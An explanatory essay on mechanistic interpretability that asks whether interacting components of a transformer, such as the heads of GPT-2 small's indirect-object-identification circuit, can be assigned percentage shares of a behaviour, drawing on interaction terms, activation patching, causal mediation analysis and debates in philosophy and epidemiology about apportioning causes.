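# Whether Interacting Mechanisms in a Neural Network Have Well-Defined Relative Weights

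## What it means to say that a mechanism accounts for a share of a behaviour

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. Researchers often find that several parts contribute to the same behaviour and want to say how much each contributes, for example, that one group of components accounts for 60% of the effect and another for the rest. Such a percentage has an obvious meaning if the contributions are additive, but often they are not, and then it is unclear what the percentage measures.

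Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual description of how these vectors change. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. This running sum is called the residual stream, and layers pass information to each other only through it. An attention head moves information between tokens. It reads the stream at some positions in the text, giving more weight to some than to others, and writes what it has read into the stream at another position. MLP blocks, the other main components, work on one position at a time. Every component simply adds its output to the stream, but it computes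 that output from the stream in a more complicated way, so what a late head writes can depend on what an early head wrote.

A circuit is a small set of these components and their connections that is responsible for a particular behaviour. Researchers usually test whether removing a proposed circuit damages the behaviour and whether the circuit alone reproduces it. Li and Subramani (2026) call these tests necessity and sufficiency in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. "Mechanism" is a looser term for anything from a single head to a whole circuit that a researcher can switch between an active state and a reference state, which counts as "off".

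### The indirect object identification task

The usual test case is a small grammar task called indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, and not "John", the subject.

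A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Performance on the task is measured by the logit difference, which is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". One advantage of this measure, according to Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, is that it is unaffected by components that raise both names' scores equally, such as those that only detect that some name should come next.

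A person could solve the task by listing the names, striking out the one that occurs twice and giving the one left over. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that together do roughly this, and sorted them into seven groups:

- Name movers, of which there are three, copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the output, normally the indirect object.
- Backup name movers do little of this in the intact network but take over some of the copying when the name movers are off.
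- Negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, and so work against the right answer.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name.
- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John", look back to the first, and signal that the name is a repeat.
- Previous-token heads copy information about each token to the position just after it.
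- Induction heads use that copied information to detect the repeated name by a second route.

The circuit dates from 2022 and GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but researchers still use it as their example. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, June 2026) calls it the most common benchmark for methods that locate behaviours inside a network. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test a method for finding backup heads. It remains in use partly because Wang and colleagues established its labels by hand, switching off whole groups of heads as well as single ones. Few other circuits have labels established in this way, independently of the score under test.

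### Switching a mechanism off

Researchers can't simply switch off an attention head, so they replace its output during a run and recompute everything after it. They differ on what to replace the output with.

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. This is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they preferred mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of texts. This removes information that varies across the set, such as which name the head is passing on, and keeps information that doesn't, such as the fact that it is passing on a name. The reference set therefore has to be chosen carefully. An average over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice,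 which is half the solution, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

Activation patching replaces the head's output with its output from a run on a different prompt. The choice of prompt determines which information changes. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example of a network completing "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and the type of sentence. Patching from the same sentence in Italian changes the language and can leave the recall of the fact untouched. Each replacement is a different reference state, and a mechanism's share can change with the reference state.

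Patching also works in two directions. In noising, the researcher runs the network on the normal prompt, replaces a mechanism's activation with the one from the reference prompt, and checks how much of the behaviour is lost. In denoising, the researcher runs the network on the reference prompt, inserts the mechanism's activation from the normal prompt, and checks how much of the behaviour returns. Noising tests whether the mechanism is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither result implies the other.

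### Four runs, two answers

With two mechanisms, A and B, and one output, such as the logit difference, four runs cover every combination of active and inactive. Y11 is the output with both active, Y10 with only A active, Y01 with only B active, and Y00 with neither. A mechanism is active when the researcher does not intervene on it. B may well behave differently in the Y01 run than in the Y11 run, because A's absence has changed B's input.

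Suppose the four runs come out like this:

| | B active | B in reference state |
|---|---|---|
| A active | Y11 = 10 | Y10 = 2 |
| A in reference state | Y01 = 4 | Y00 = 0 |

A percentage share is a fraction of the total effect, Y11 − Y00, which is 10 here. Switching A on while B is off raises the output from 0 to 2, so A's added effect, Y10 − Y00, is 20% of the total. Switching A off while B is on lowers the output from 10 to 4, so A's removal effect, Y11 − Y01, is 60% of the total. B's added effect is 4, or 40%, and its removal effect is 8, or 80%. The two added effects sum to 60% of the total, leaving 40% unassigned, while the two removal effects sum to 140%.

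The discrepancy has an exact size. The interaction term is

I = Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00,

which here is 10 − 2 − 4 + 0 = 4. Grouping the same four numbers differently gives

I = (Y11 − Y01) − (Y10 − Y00),

which is A's removal effect minus its added effect, 6 − 2. The corresponding grouping for B gives 8 − 4. So the two effects of a mechanism always differ by I, and I is the same for both mechanisms.

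Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove this identity for patching. In their version, A is a single component and B is everything that carries information around A to later layers. Denoising then measures A's added effect and noising measures its removal effect, so a noising score always includes the interaction. In the same paper, they define a cross-interaction on the losses for several components ablated together, and its sign is opposite to that of I. In the example, the separate losses are 6 and 8 and the joint loss is 10, so the cross-interaction is −4, while I is 4.

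Published percentages follow different conventions. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, run a model on a clean prompt, on a corrupted prompt, and on the corrupted prompt with one component's clean activation restored. They divide the logit difference that the restoration recovers by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. If A is the restored component and B is the rest of the network, that ratio is A's added effect divided by the total effect, which is 20% in the example. Noising, which Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the current default for measuring component importance, would give 60%.

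The best-known percentage about the IOI circuit is a different ratio, Y10 divided by Y11, where A is the circuit and B is the other heads. Wang and colleagues report that the circuit achieves 87% of the full model's performance, because mean-ablating the heads outside it lowers the logit difference by only 0.46, from 3.56. This is a fair test of whether the circuit can do the task alone. It does not show that the other heads account for the remaining 13%, because the ratio leaves out Y01 and Y00 and so does not measure what those heads do when the circuit is off.

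### What would make one number the share

Each percentage in the example is the correct answer to some question. An engineer who plans to delete A from the working network needs the removal effect of 6 to know how much the behaviour would change. Someone who wants to know how much A contributes without B needs the added effect of 2. The difficulty arises when someone claims that A accounts for a certain percentage and B for the remainder without saying which question this answers.

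To make such a claim, one has to divide the 4 units of interaction between A and B. If a fraction λ goes to A and the rest to B, A's part is 2 + 4λ and B's part is 4 + 4(1 − λ), which always add up to 10. With λ = 1, A has 60% and B has 40%. With λ = 0, A has 20% and B has 80%. Switching B on first gives the λ = 1 split, because B raises the output from 0 to 4 and A then raises it from 4 to 10. Switching A on first gives the λ = 0 split, because A raises the output from 0 to 2 and B then raises it from 2 to 10. Values of λ in between are equally consistent with the four runs.

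If I is zero, there is nothing to divide and λ drops out. Otherwise, if anything fixes λ, it might be the purpose of the person asking, provided that purpose specifies what state the other mechanism should be in. There might also be a good general argument for one rule of division, such as an even split, which would give A 40% here. The order of computation is a poor basis for choosing λ, because the fact that a head in layer 3 runs before a head in layer 9 gives no reason to credit either of them with an effect that needs both.

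In the example, λ is still open even though A and B are stipulated to be real, so doubts about λ are separate from doubts about whether the mechanisms exist. Those doubts are also unresolved. Li and Subramani ran two automated circuit-finding methods on six tasks, including IOI, in five models. At the level of heads and MLP blocks, the circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components. Circuits that a single method found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 56%. If a researcher has picked out the wrong components, no rule for dividing effects will fix that.

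More precise measurement would not make the two effects agree either. Vaidvanathan and colleagues estimated both for every head in the IOI circuit on 1,000 pairs of prompts. For the S-inhibition head labelled L7H9 (layer 7, head 9, both counted from zero), the added effect is 0.197 with a 95% margin of 0.013, and the removal effect is 0.991 with a margin of 0.033. The removal effect is about five times the added effect, and the difference between them is more than 20 times the larger margin. Individual prompts vary a good deal (for 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the added effect across prompts is larger than the absolute value of its mean), but the averages are precise, so a larger sample would narrow the margins and leave the two effects about as far apart.

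## When contributions add up

A mechanism's removal effect minus its added effect equals the interaction term I, so the two effects are equal only when I is zero. This was shown earlier for A, and it also holds for B because (Y11 − Y10) − (Y01 − Y00) is also I.

A's share is its added effect if it is turned on first and its removal effect if it is turned on second. A's and B's shares are therefore each the same in both orders exactly when I = 0.

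If the total effect, T = Y11 − Y00, isn't zero, the same condition determines whether the shares sum to 100%. The two added effects sum to T − I, and the two removal effects sum to T + I. In the earlier table, T was 10 and I was 4, so the shares summed to 60% for adding and 140% for removal. If Y11 were 6 and the other three outputs were unchanged, the interaction term I would be zero. A's effect would then be 2 and B's would be 4 regardless of which was turned on first, giving shares of 33% and 67%.

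Percentages that sum to 100% do not prove additivity, because switching the mechanisms on one after the other gives credits that sum to T however they interact. The test for additivity is whether the reverse order gives the same split.

### More than two mechanisms

With n mechanisms there are 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive. Write Y(S) for the output when exactly the mechanisms in the set S are active. The Möbius expansion, which uses the same inclusion-exclusion rule as counting overlapping sets, gives each set its own term:

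m(S) = the sum, over all subsets R of S, of (−1)^(|S| − |R|) × Y(R),

where |S| is the number of mechanisms in S. Each term is what remains of the joint effect of S after subtracting the terms of all the smaller sets inside it. For three mechanisms, with Y110 for the run in which A and B are active and C is not, there are seven terms besides the baseline Y000:

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| m(A) | Y100 − Y000 |
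| m(B) | Y010 − Y000 |
| m(C) | Y001 − Y000 |
| m(AB) | Y110 − Y100 − Y010 + Y000 |
| m(AC) | Y101 − Y100 − Y001 + Y000 |
| m(BC) | Y011 − Y010 − Y001 + Y000 |
| m(ABC) | Y111 − Y110 − Y101 − Y011 + Y100 + Y010 + Y001 − Y000 |

The seven terms sum to the total effect, Y111 − Y000, because every intermediate run cancels. Y110, for example, appears with a plus sign in m(AB) and a minus sign in m(ABC).

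A's effect is m(A) when nothing else is active, m(A) + m(AB) when only B is active, and m(A) + m(AB) + m(AC) + m(ABC) when B and C are both active. If every term of order two and above is zero, all of these equal m(A), so the order in which the mechanisms are switched on makes no difference. Conversely, suppose A's effect is a fixed amount a, whichever other mechanisms are active. Then m(AB), which is A's effect with B on minus its effect with B off, is a − a = 0. Likewise, m(ABC) is a − a − a + a = 0, and the remaining higher terms are zero for the same reason. Additivity for n mechanisms is therefore equivalent to all terms of order two and above being zero.

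Checking pairs isn't enough to show that contributions add up. Suppose the output is 1 when A, B and C are all active and 0 otherwise. All three pair terms are zero, since any two mechanisms do nothing while the third is off, but the three-way term m(ABC) is 1. Testing the pairs with the third mechanism off would show no interaction, while testing them with it on would show an interaction of 1 in every pair.

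Comparing one mechanism's added and removal effects isn't enough to establish additivity either, because its interactions with different partners can cancel. In the IOI circuit, Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured an added effect of −0.361 and a removal effect of −0.359 for the head L11H2, one of the backup name movers. Although these nearly equal effects make the head look additive, switching off the three name movers changed its removal effect from −0.36 to +0.24, which means it went from hurting the task to helping it.

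A complete test quickly becomes impractical. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have 2²⁶, or about 67 million, combinations for each prompt. Treating the seven groups of heads as seven mechanisms reduces this to 128, but the test then doesn't show how the heads combine within each group.

### The same quantities in causal mediation analysis

Statisticians use causal mediation analysis to measure how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and its notation can describe the entries in the four-run table. In a network, the cause is the change from a reference prompt a′ to a normal prompt a, and the mediator M is a component such as an attention head. Y(a, M(a′)) is the output on the normal prompt with M set to its value on the reference prompt. This is Y01 if A is the component and B is everything that bypasses it.

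| Quantity | Four-run table | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | Y11 − Y00 | 10 |
| Natural indirect effect (NIE) | Y11 − Y01 | 6 |
| Pure indirect effect (PIE) | Y10 − Y00 | 2 |
| Pure direct effect (PDE) | Y01 − Y00 | 4 |
| Mediated interaction (INT) | Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00 | 4 |

"Indirect" here means through the component, and "direct" means around it. Noising measures NIE, which equals PIE + INT, and denoising measures PIE. The total effect is PIE + PDE + INT, so the interaction remains a separate term even in a complete accounting. Vaidvanathan and colleagues note that Judea Pearl's original 2001 definition of the natural indirect effect is what they call the PIE. An NIE can therefore be the effect of adding the component in one paper and the effect of removing it in another.

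Some information goes around every component of a transformer, because the existing contents of the residual stream carry on to the next layer, along with the output of the other heads in the same layer. Together these form the bypass, which carries information from the normal prompt in noising and from the reference prompt in denoising. Later components receive the sum of a head's output and its bypass, and the effect of one can depend on the other.

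Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that INT is zero if changing the prompt leaves either the component or its bypass unchanged, or if the later layers respond separately to the changes in the component and the bypass, as they would if the output were a linear function of the stream. Otherwise, the size of INT depends on how curved the function is and how far apart the prompts are.

Exact additivity occurs in artificial networks. Tracr, a compiler that turns small hand-written programs into transformer weights, stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream. Vaidvanathan and colleagues checked 129 such programs and found that in 99 of them, interactions were below 0.00001 for every component and pair of inputs. These compiled models often serve as tests for circuit-finding methods, so a method can do well on them without having to handle interactions.

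The same paper proves that the loss from switching off a set of components is the sum of the individual removal effects, plus one cross-interaction for every subset of two or more components. Each removal effect can split into its PIE and INT. The proof uses the same inclusion-exclusion argument, starting from the intact network and removing components. For pairs, the cross-interaction has the opposite sign to I, as before, but for sets of three it has the same sign as the Möbius term.

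The theorem can be applied to the IOI circuit and the 118 heads outside it. Ablating a head here means replacing its output with its output on a paired prompt that has three unrelated names. Ablating the circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other heads lowers it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 heads lowers it by 3.68, which is less than ablating the circuit alone. The cross-interaction is −2.52, so I is 2.52.

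The removal effects are 129% of the 3.68 for the circuit and 39% for the other heads, while the added effects are 61% and −29%. The other heads help when the circuit is on and push towards the wrong name when it is off, so even the sign of their share depends on which effect the researcher chooses. With an interaction this large, there is no sensible way to divide the 3.68 into a percentage for the circuit and a percentage for the other heads.

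### Bricklayers, forces and heights

Philosophers and biologists worried about dividing an effect among its causes long before artificial neural networks existed. In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill used the term Composition of Causes for the additive case, in which causes acting together produce the sum of what each would produce alone (I = 0 in the notation used here). One of his examples is the weight of a body, which is the sum of the weights of its particles. He contrasted this with chemistry, where the properties of water are not the sum of those of hydrogen and oxygen, and he thought the additive case was far more common.

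The geneticist Richard Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a paper from 1974, explained the difference with bricks. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each has laid. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. He concluded that when causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values" to each cause of a single event. (His main target was the analysis of variance, which divides up the variation in a population.)

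Suppose the bricklayers would lay 600 and 400 bricks alone and 1,000 together. Then I is zero and the shares are 60% and 40%. If building anything takes both mortar and a bricklayer, then Y11 is 1,000, the other three outputs are 0, and the interaction is the entire wall. Counting litres of mortar doesn't help, because that measures how much mortar went in, not what the wall would have been without it. Similarly, the size of a head's output doesn't show how much the answer depends on it, since a large activation might have no effect and a small one might be indispensable.

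Lewontin says that we could assign quantities to causes only if they were "utterly independent". Two heads in the same layer are independent in one sense, because neither can read the other's output. But a later MLP block reads the sum of what they write and might respond only when both have written something. The physical separation of two mechanisms therefore doesn't guarantee additivity. Their effects on the output must be independent, and the four runs test that directly.

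In *Apportioning causal responsibility*, first published in 1988, Elliott Sober (2010) compares two questions that look alike: whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity, and whether Jane's height is due more to her genes or to her environment. We can answer the first with classical physics. Newton's law gives the gravitational force from the masses, and Coulomb's law gives the electrical force from the charges, so we can calculate each force without knowing the other. No comparable law gives the number of centimetres that Jane's genes would produce by themselves.

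Sober distinguishes how much a cause contributed from how much difference it made. For the particle, the two amounts are the same. If gravity supplies 3 newtons and electricity supplies 1 newton in the same direction, gravity contributed 3 newtons, and removing it would reduce the total force by 3 newtons. For Jane, we can ask how much taller or shorter she would have been with other genes or another upbringing, but her genes did not contribute a separate amount of her height.

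Researchers can use a method called direct logit attribution to calculate how much each component's output adds to the logit of a particular word in a single run. This works because the residual stream is a sum of what the components have written, and the final logits are a linear function of the stream, apart from a normalisation step that rescales it. The contributions therefore add up in every transformer, but a component's contribution needn't equal the difference that component made to the logit.

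A component's direct contribution can differ from the effect of removing it, as the earlier table shows. Suppose A directly adds 2 to the logit difference, and B adds 4 if A is off but 8 if A is on, because B uses A's output. This gives the four outputs in the table: 10, 2, 4 and 0. Direct logit attribution on the intact run assigns 2 to A and 8 to B, or 20% and 80%. But switching off A lowers the logit difference by 6. The method assigns all of the interaction to B only because B comes later and writes it.

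### What else a percentage needs

Additivity makes the effects well defined, but it doesn't make them a sensible basis for percentages. One reason is that the percentages divide a change from the reference state, not the whole output. Suppose one version of Jane's genes adds 4 cm to her height on any diet, and a better diet adds 6 cm with either version. She would be 160 cm tall with neither advantage and 170 cm with both. The interaction is zero, so the 10 cm gain divides into 40% from genes and 60% from diet. Her full height doesn't divide this way, because the first 160 cm also needed genes and food. The question of how much of Jane's height is due to her genes therefore has no answer, even though Mill's principle holds here.

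Opposing effects are a different problem. Suppose A raises the output by 5 and B lowers it by 3, regardless of what the other is doing. The total effect is 2, so A's share is 250% and B's is −150%. These shares sum to 100% and don't depend on the order, but saying that A accounts for 250% of a behaviour isn't very informative. The IOI circuit has heads like B, such as the negative name mover L10H7, whose removal effect is −1.25, or −34% of the heads' combined effect of 3.68.

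Dividing by the sum of the absolute effects instead gives A 5/8 and B 3/8. These fractions measure how much each mechanism moves the output, in either direction. They are reasonable to report, but they are not shares of the total effect, and they hide that B's effect opposes A's.

Opposing effects can also bring the total close to zero, which makes the shares unstable. With effects of 5 and −4.9, the total is 0.1 and the shares are 5,000% and −4,900%. If the first effect measures 5.1 on a new sample of prompts, a change of only 2%, both shares roughly halve, to 2,550% and −2,450%.

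Grouping mechanisms can hide negative contributions. Three additive mechanisms with effects of 5, −3 and 2 have shares of 125%, −75% and 50%. If a researcher treats the first two as one mechanism, its effect is 2, and the shares become 50% and 50%. Both sets of figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the second will not know that part of the network opposes the behaviour.

The last difficulty is averaging across prompts. Suppose that A contributes 8 and B contributes 2 on half the prompts, and A contributes 2 and B contributes 8 on the rest. A's average share is 50%, but its share on any one prompt is either 80% or 20%. The result can also depend on the method of averaging. If the effects of A and B are 9 and 1 on one prompt and 1 and 1 on another, A's share of the summed effects is 10/12, or 83%, but the average of its two shares is 70%. Finally, an interaction of 4 on half the prompts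 and −4 on the rest averages to zero, even though the effects are not additive on any prompt.

So a single percentage has a definite and useful meaning when all of the following hold:

- The researcher has fixed the reference state, the output scale and the grouping of components into mechanisms, and reports them along with the percentage.
- Every interaction term of order two and above is zero, on individual inputs as well as on average.
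- All the effects have the same sign, and the total is well away from zero.
- The shares are roughly the same across the inputs in the average.

In practice, no trained network will meet the second condition exactly. For two mechanisms, the gap between a mechanism's added share and its removal share is I/T, so an interaction of 5% of the total effect leaves each share uncertain by five percentage points. That is tolerable for a claim that A accounts for about two thirds of the effect, but not for a claim that A matters slightly more than B.

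### Factual recall as an additive behaviour

The best-known claim that a transformer behaviour is additive comes from Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*. They studied how Pythia-2.8b, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They found that the model treats the prompt's two clues, the subject (the Colosseum) and the relation (being in a country), partly separately.

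Some attention heads, called subject heads, read the subject and raise the scores of facts about it, such as Italy and Rome. Relation heads read the relation and raise the scores of many countries, with little regard to which one is right. Mixed heads do both, and MLP blocks also raise the scores of many countries. Italy ends up with the highest score because it is raised both as a fact about the subject and as a country. Subject heads raise the scores of facts about the subject even when those facts are irrelevant to the prompt. For example, one head raises the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan when the prompt asks for his country.

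Chughtai and colleagues call a behaviour additive if it meets three conditions. Several components must independently and directly raise the score of the right answer. They must do so in different ways, with different effects on the other possible answers. Their contributions must also reinforce each other on the right answer, even if some of them would not produce it alone. This definition differs from having a zero interaction term. The second and third conditions don't concern interactions, and the evidence for the first came mainly from direct logit attribution, whose contributions add up in any transformer.

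Their toy example happens to be additive in both senses. A model has to decide whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant bias subtracts 1.5. For a number such as 12, the score is 0.5 with both circuits on, −0.5 with either one alone and −1.5 with neither, so I is zero. (On the final true-or-false answer it isn't, because the model says "true" only with both.)

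Patching the top relation heads in the trained model did not reduce performance on average, which suggests that those heads ignore the subject. But the paper also reports that some subject heads depend on the relation because it affects where they attend, and that relation heads may depend more on the subject in larger models. Either kind of dependence could produce an interaction. The paper makes a good case that the model combines several separate clues, but it doesn't establish that each clue has the same effect whether or not the others are present, which would have to be true to assign each one a percentage.

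*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still summarises this line of work as showing that several mechanisms combine additively to drive factual recall.

*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) tests additivity more directly. It studies facts that change over time, with prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The year can affect the answer by two main routes. The model can combine it with the subject's name early on, or the last position in the prompt can attend to it directly. These are not the mechanisms that Chughtai and colleagues identified, so the experiment tests a related claim. The researchers blocked attention to the year from every later position except the ones they chose, which gave them a four-run table for each model,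 with both routes open, only the first, only the second, or neither. They measured the logit of the right answer minus that of an answer that was right in a different year.

In three of the models, the two separate gains summed to within 5% of the gain with both routes open, and the difference was not statistically significant. In the fourth, a DeepSeek model, the sum fell short by 7%, a significant difference that corresponds to a small positive interaction. Niwa and colleagues report that the gains also add up on individual prompts, so the average result is not just due to interactions cancelling across prompts. These results are about as close to additivity as anyone could expect from a trained model, and very different from those for the IOI circuit.

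With both routes open, the models recovered only 69% to 90% of the gain they get when every position can read the year. A route that accounts for 70% of the two-route gain would therefore account for between 48% and 63% of the full gain, so the researcher has to say which total the percentage refers to.

The shares also vary with the type of fact. In the four models, the route through the subject's name supplied 64–75% of the two-route gain for political and other positions that a person held, but 20–46% for membership of a sports team. Which facts relied more on which route was largely consistent across the models, and separate patching experiments showed the same difference between positions and teams, so the variation is not just noise. A percentage is reasonable for each relation in each model, but a single figure for all time-dependent facts would mostly reflect the mix of questions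 about politicians and footballers in the dataset.

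## Mechanisms that need each other

Two mechanisms are AND-like if their interaction term is positive because each needs the other in order to help. In the pure case, the output is 1 with both active and 0 otherwise:

| | B active | B in reference state |
|---|---|---|
| A active | Y11 = 1 | Y10 = 0 |
| A in reference state | Y01 = 0 | Y00 = 0 |

The total effect and the interaction term are both 1. Switching A on while B is off does nothing, so A's added effect is 0% of the total, but switching A off while B is on removes the whole effect, so A's removal effect is 100%. The same holds for B, so the shares sum to 0% or 200%, depending on the test. If a researcher switches the mechanisms on one after the other, the whole effect is attributed to the second. In this report's first example, 4 of the 10 units could be divided between the mechanisms in different ways. Here the whole effect can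 be, so A's share could be anything from 0% to 100%.

An interaction term can be positive without the relation being AND-like. In the IOI circuit, the negative name mover L10H7 has an added effect of −1.61 and a removal effect of −1.25, so its interaction with the rest of the network is +0.37. The head hurts task performance in both tests, and the interaction is positive only because the head does less harm when the rest of the network is working normally.

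Usually each mechanism does a little alone. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 person-years: 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke, and 12 for those who do both. If these differences are all causal, the effects are:

| | Added effect | Removal effect |
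|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 4 − 1 = 3 | 12 − 3 = 9 |
| Drinking | 3 − 1 = 2 | 12 − 4 = 8 |

The total effect is 11, including an interaction term of 6. The added effects are 27% and 18% of the total, which leaves more than half unassigned. The removal effects are 82% and 73% of the total, which sum to 155%.

### Equally important, but not half each

In the pure case, A and B are equally important, but this symmetry alone doesn't show that each produced half of the effect. Swapping the labels A and B leaves the four outputs unchanged, so any measure that depends only on those outputs must give both mechanisms the same score. That score could be 0% or 100% as well as 50%. It has to be 50% only if the two scores must sum to 100%. The four runs give no reason to require that, and their output is never 0.5. A later section considers whether other arguments support an even split.

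Biologists and philosophers have had a similar argument about "causal parity", the view that genes are on a par with the other causes of a trait. Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez (2021) review this debate in *Interactionism, Post-interactionism, and Causal Complexity*. The philosopher Kenneth Schaffner accepts parity in the sense that genes and other molecules are each necessary and are only sufficient together, but he still thinks genes deserve a special place in research. Parity in this sense concerns the kind of role a cause has, and does not imply what fraction of the trait each cause accounts for.

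Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez also object to the opposite mistake, which is to conclude that interacting causes can't be compared at all. The four-run table supports them on this point. The difference between the two removal effects is

(Y11 − Y01) − (Y11 − Y10) = Y10 − Y01,

which is also the difference between the two added effects. Smoking therefore has a larger effect than drinking by exactly 1 case in both tests, even though its share of the total ranges from 27% to 82%. For two mechanisms, the tests always agree on which effect is larger and by how much. They disagree on the ratio, which is 3 to 2 for the added effects and 9 to 8 for the removal effects. With three or more mechanisms, even the ranking can change.

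A symmetrical relation can also look one-sided in a particular population. Rothman and Greenland's example is yellow shanks, a trait in fowl that requires both certain genes and a diet of yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will see the trait in only one of them and call it genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some of the birds white corn, will call it environmental, and both farmers will be right about what causes the variation in their own flocks.

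Suppose that birds develop yellow shanks only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn, and that 90% of a flock eats the corn and 20% has the genes. Giving the genes to every bird instead of to none would raise the rate of yellow shanks from 0% to 90%. Giving the corn to every bird instead of to none would raise it from 0% to 20%. The genes appear 4.5 times as strong as the corn only because the corn is common and the genes are rare. Similarly, a mechanism's average effect over a set of prompts depends on how often its partner can contribute.

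### Counting the same cases twice

Epidemiologists often report an attributable fraction, the proportion of cases that would not have occurred without a given cause. This is the removal effect divided by all the cases, Y11, rather than by the total effect. Among people who both smoke and drink, the attributable fraction is 9/12 (75%) for smoking and 8/12 (67%) for drinking.

Kenneth Rothman's model of sufficient causes explains why these sum to 142%. A sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that together inevitably produce the disease, and each condition in the set is a component cause. If a case of cancer results from a set that includes both smoking and drinking, removing either would have prevented the case, so the case counts towards both fractions.

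Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, work through this for smoking and asbestos in a hypothetical cohort. Of 35 cases, 21 need both exposures, 9 need only smoking, 4 need only asbestos and 1 needs neither. Removing smoking would prevent 30 cases (86%), and removing asbestos would prevent 25 (71%, although the paper gives 61%). These counts add up to 55, more than the total number of cases, because both include the 21 that need both exposures. The four-run table has 35 cases with both exposures, 10 with smoking alone, 5 with asbestos alone and 1 with neither. Its interaction term is 21, the number of cases that need both.

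The match is exact because Pearce and Greenland assume that the exposures never prevent the disease and never compete to cause it. Each person for whom either exposure is enough to cause the disease would lower the interaction term by 1. In general, the interaction term gives only the difference between the number of people who need both exposures to fall ill and the number for whom either is enough.

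With more causes, the sum of the fractions has no upper limit. Ten jointly necessary causes would have fractions summing to 1,000%. Rothman and Greenland describe a dispute from the 1970s, when scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Some critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that much less than 40% was left over. The estimate may have been too high, but they can't establish that by subtraction, because the same case can be due to both smoking and work. Subtraction fails in a neural network for the same reason. If one mechanism has a removal effect of 80%, another can still have a removal effect of 80% or 100%.

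The standard example of the pure case is phenylketonuria, an inherited metabolic disorder that can cause intellectual disability. The disability requires both a faulty gene and phenylalanine in the diet, so a suitable diet can prevent it. The fractions attributable to genes and to diet are therefore each 100%. People usually call it a genetic disease, presumably because almost everyone eats phenylalanine and few people have the faulty gene, as in the first farmer's case.

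### Forcing the causes of health to sum to 100%

Krieger (2017) argues in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health* that public health researchers keep making this mistake, although others have been refuting it since the 1930s. One of her examples is Richard Doll and Richard Peto's 1981 table of the causes of cancer deaths in the United States, which attributed 35% to diet, 30% to tobacco and smaller amounts to other factors. The best estimates summed to 97%. Doll and Peto knew that causes interact and warned readers not to add the figures, but people did. In a revised table published in 1985, Peto gave the total as "200 or more" and noted that the listed figures came to about 100 only by coincidence.

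Krieger also criticises the County Health Rankings, which score the health of American counties. Their model gives 40% of the weight to social and economic factors, 30% to health behaviours, 20% to clinical care and 10% to the physical environment.

She is right about jointly necessary causes, but her claim that attributable fractions must sum to more than 100% whenever several causes contribute is too broad. For two causes to which everyone is exposed, the fractions sum to (T + I)/Y11, where T is the total effect and I is the interaction term. The sum exceeds 100% only if I exceeds the baseline, Y00. If the rate for people who both smoke and drink were 6 instead of 12, the interaction term would be zero and the fractions would be 50% and 33%, which sum to 83%.

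County Health Rankings & Roadmaps, the programme behind the rankings, replied in *Is the County Health Rankings Model Right or Wrong?* (2019). It accepted that in a model meant to explain health, interactions could push the sum of the weights far above 100%, while unmeasured factors would pull it below 100%. But it said that the weights were for compiling a ranking and that no set of weights was the true one. This is a reasonable defence of a score, since anyone who combines several measures has to decide how much each should count. It doesn't justify the reply in also suggesting that the model is a way to think about how much each factor contributes to health.

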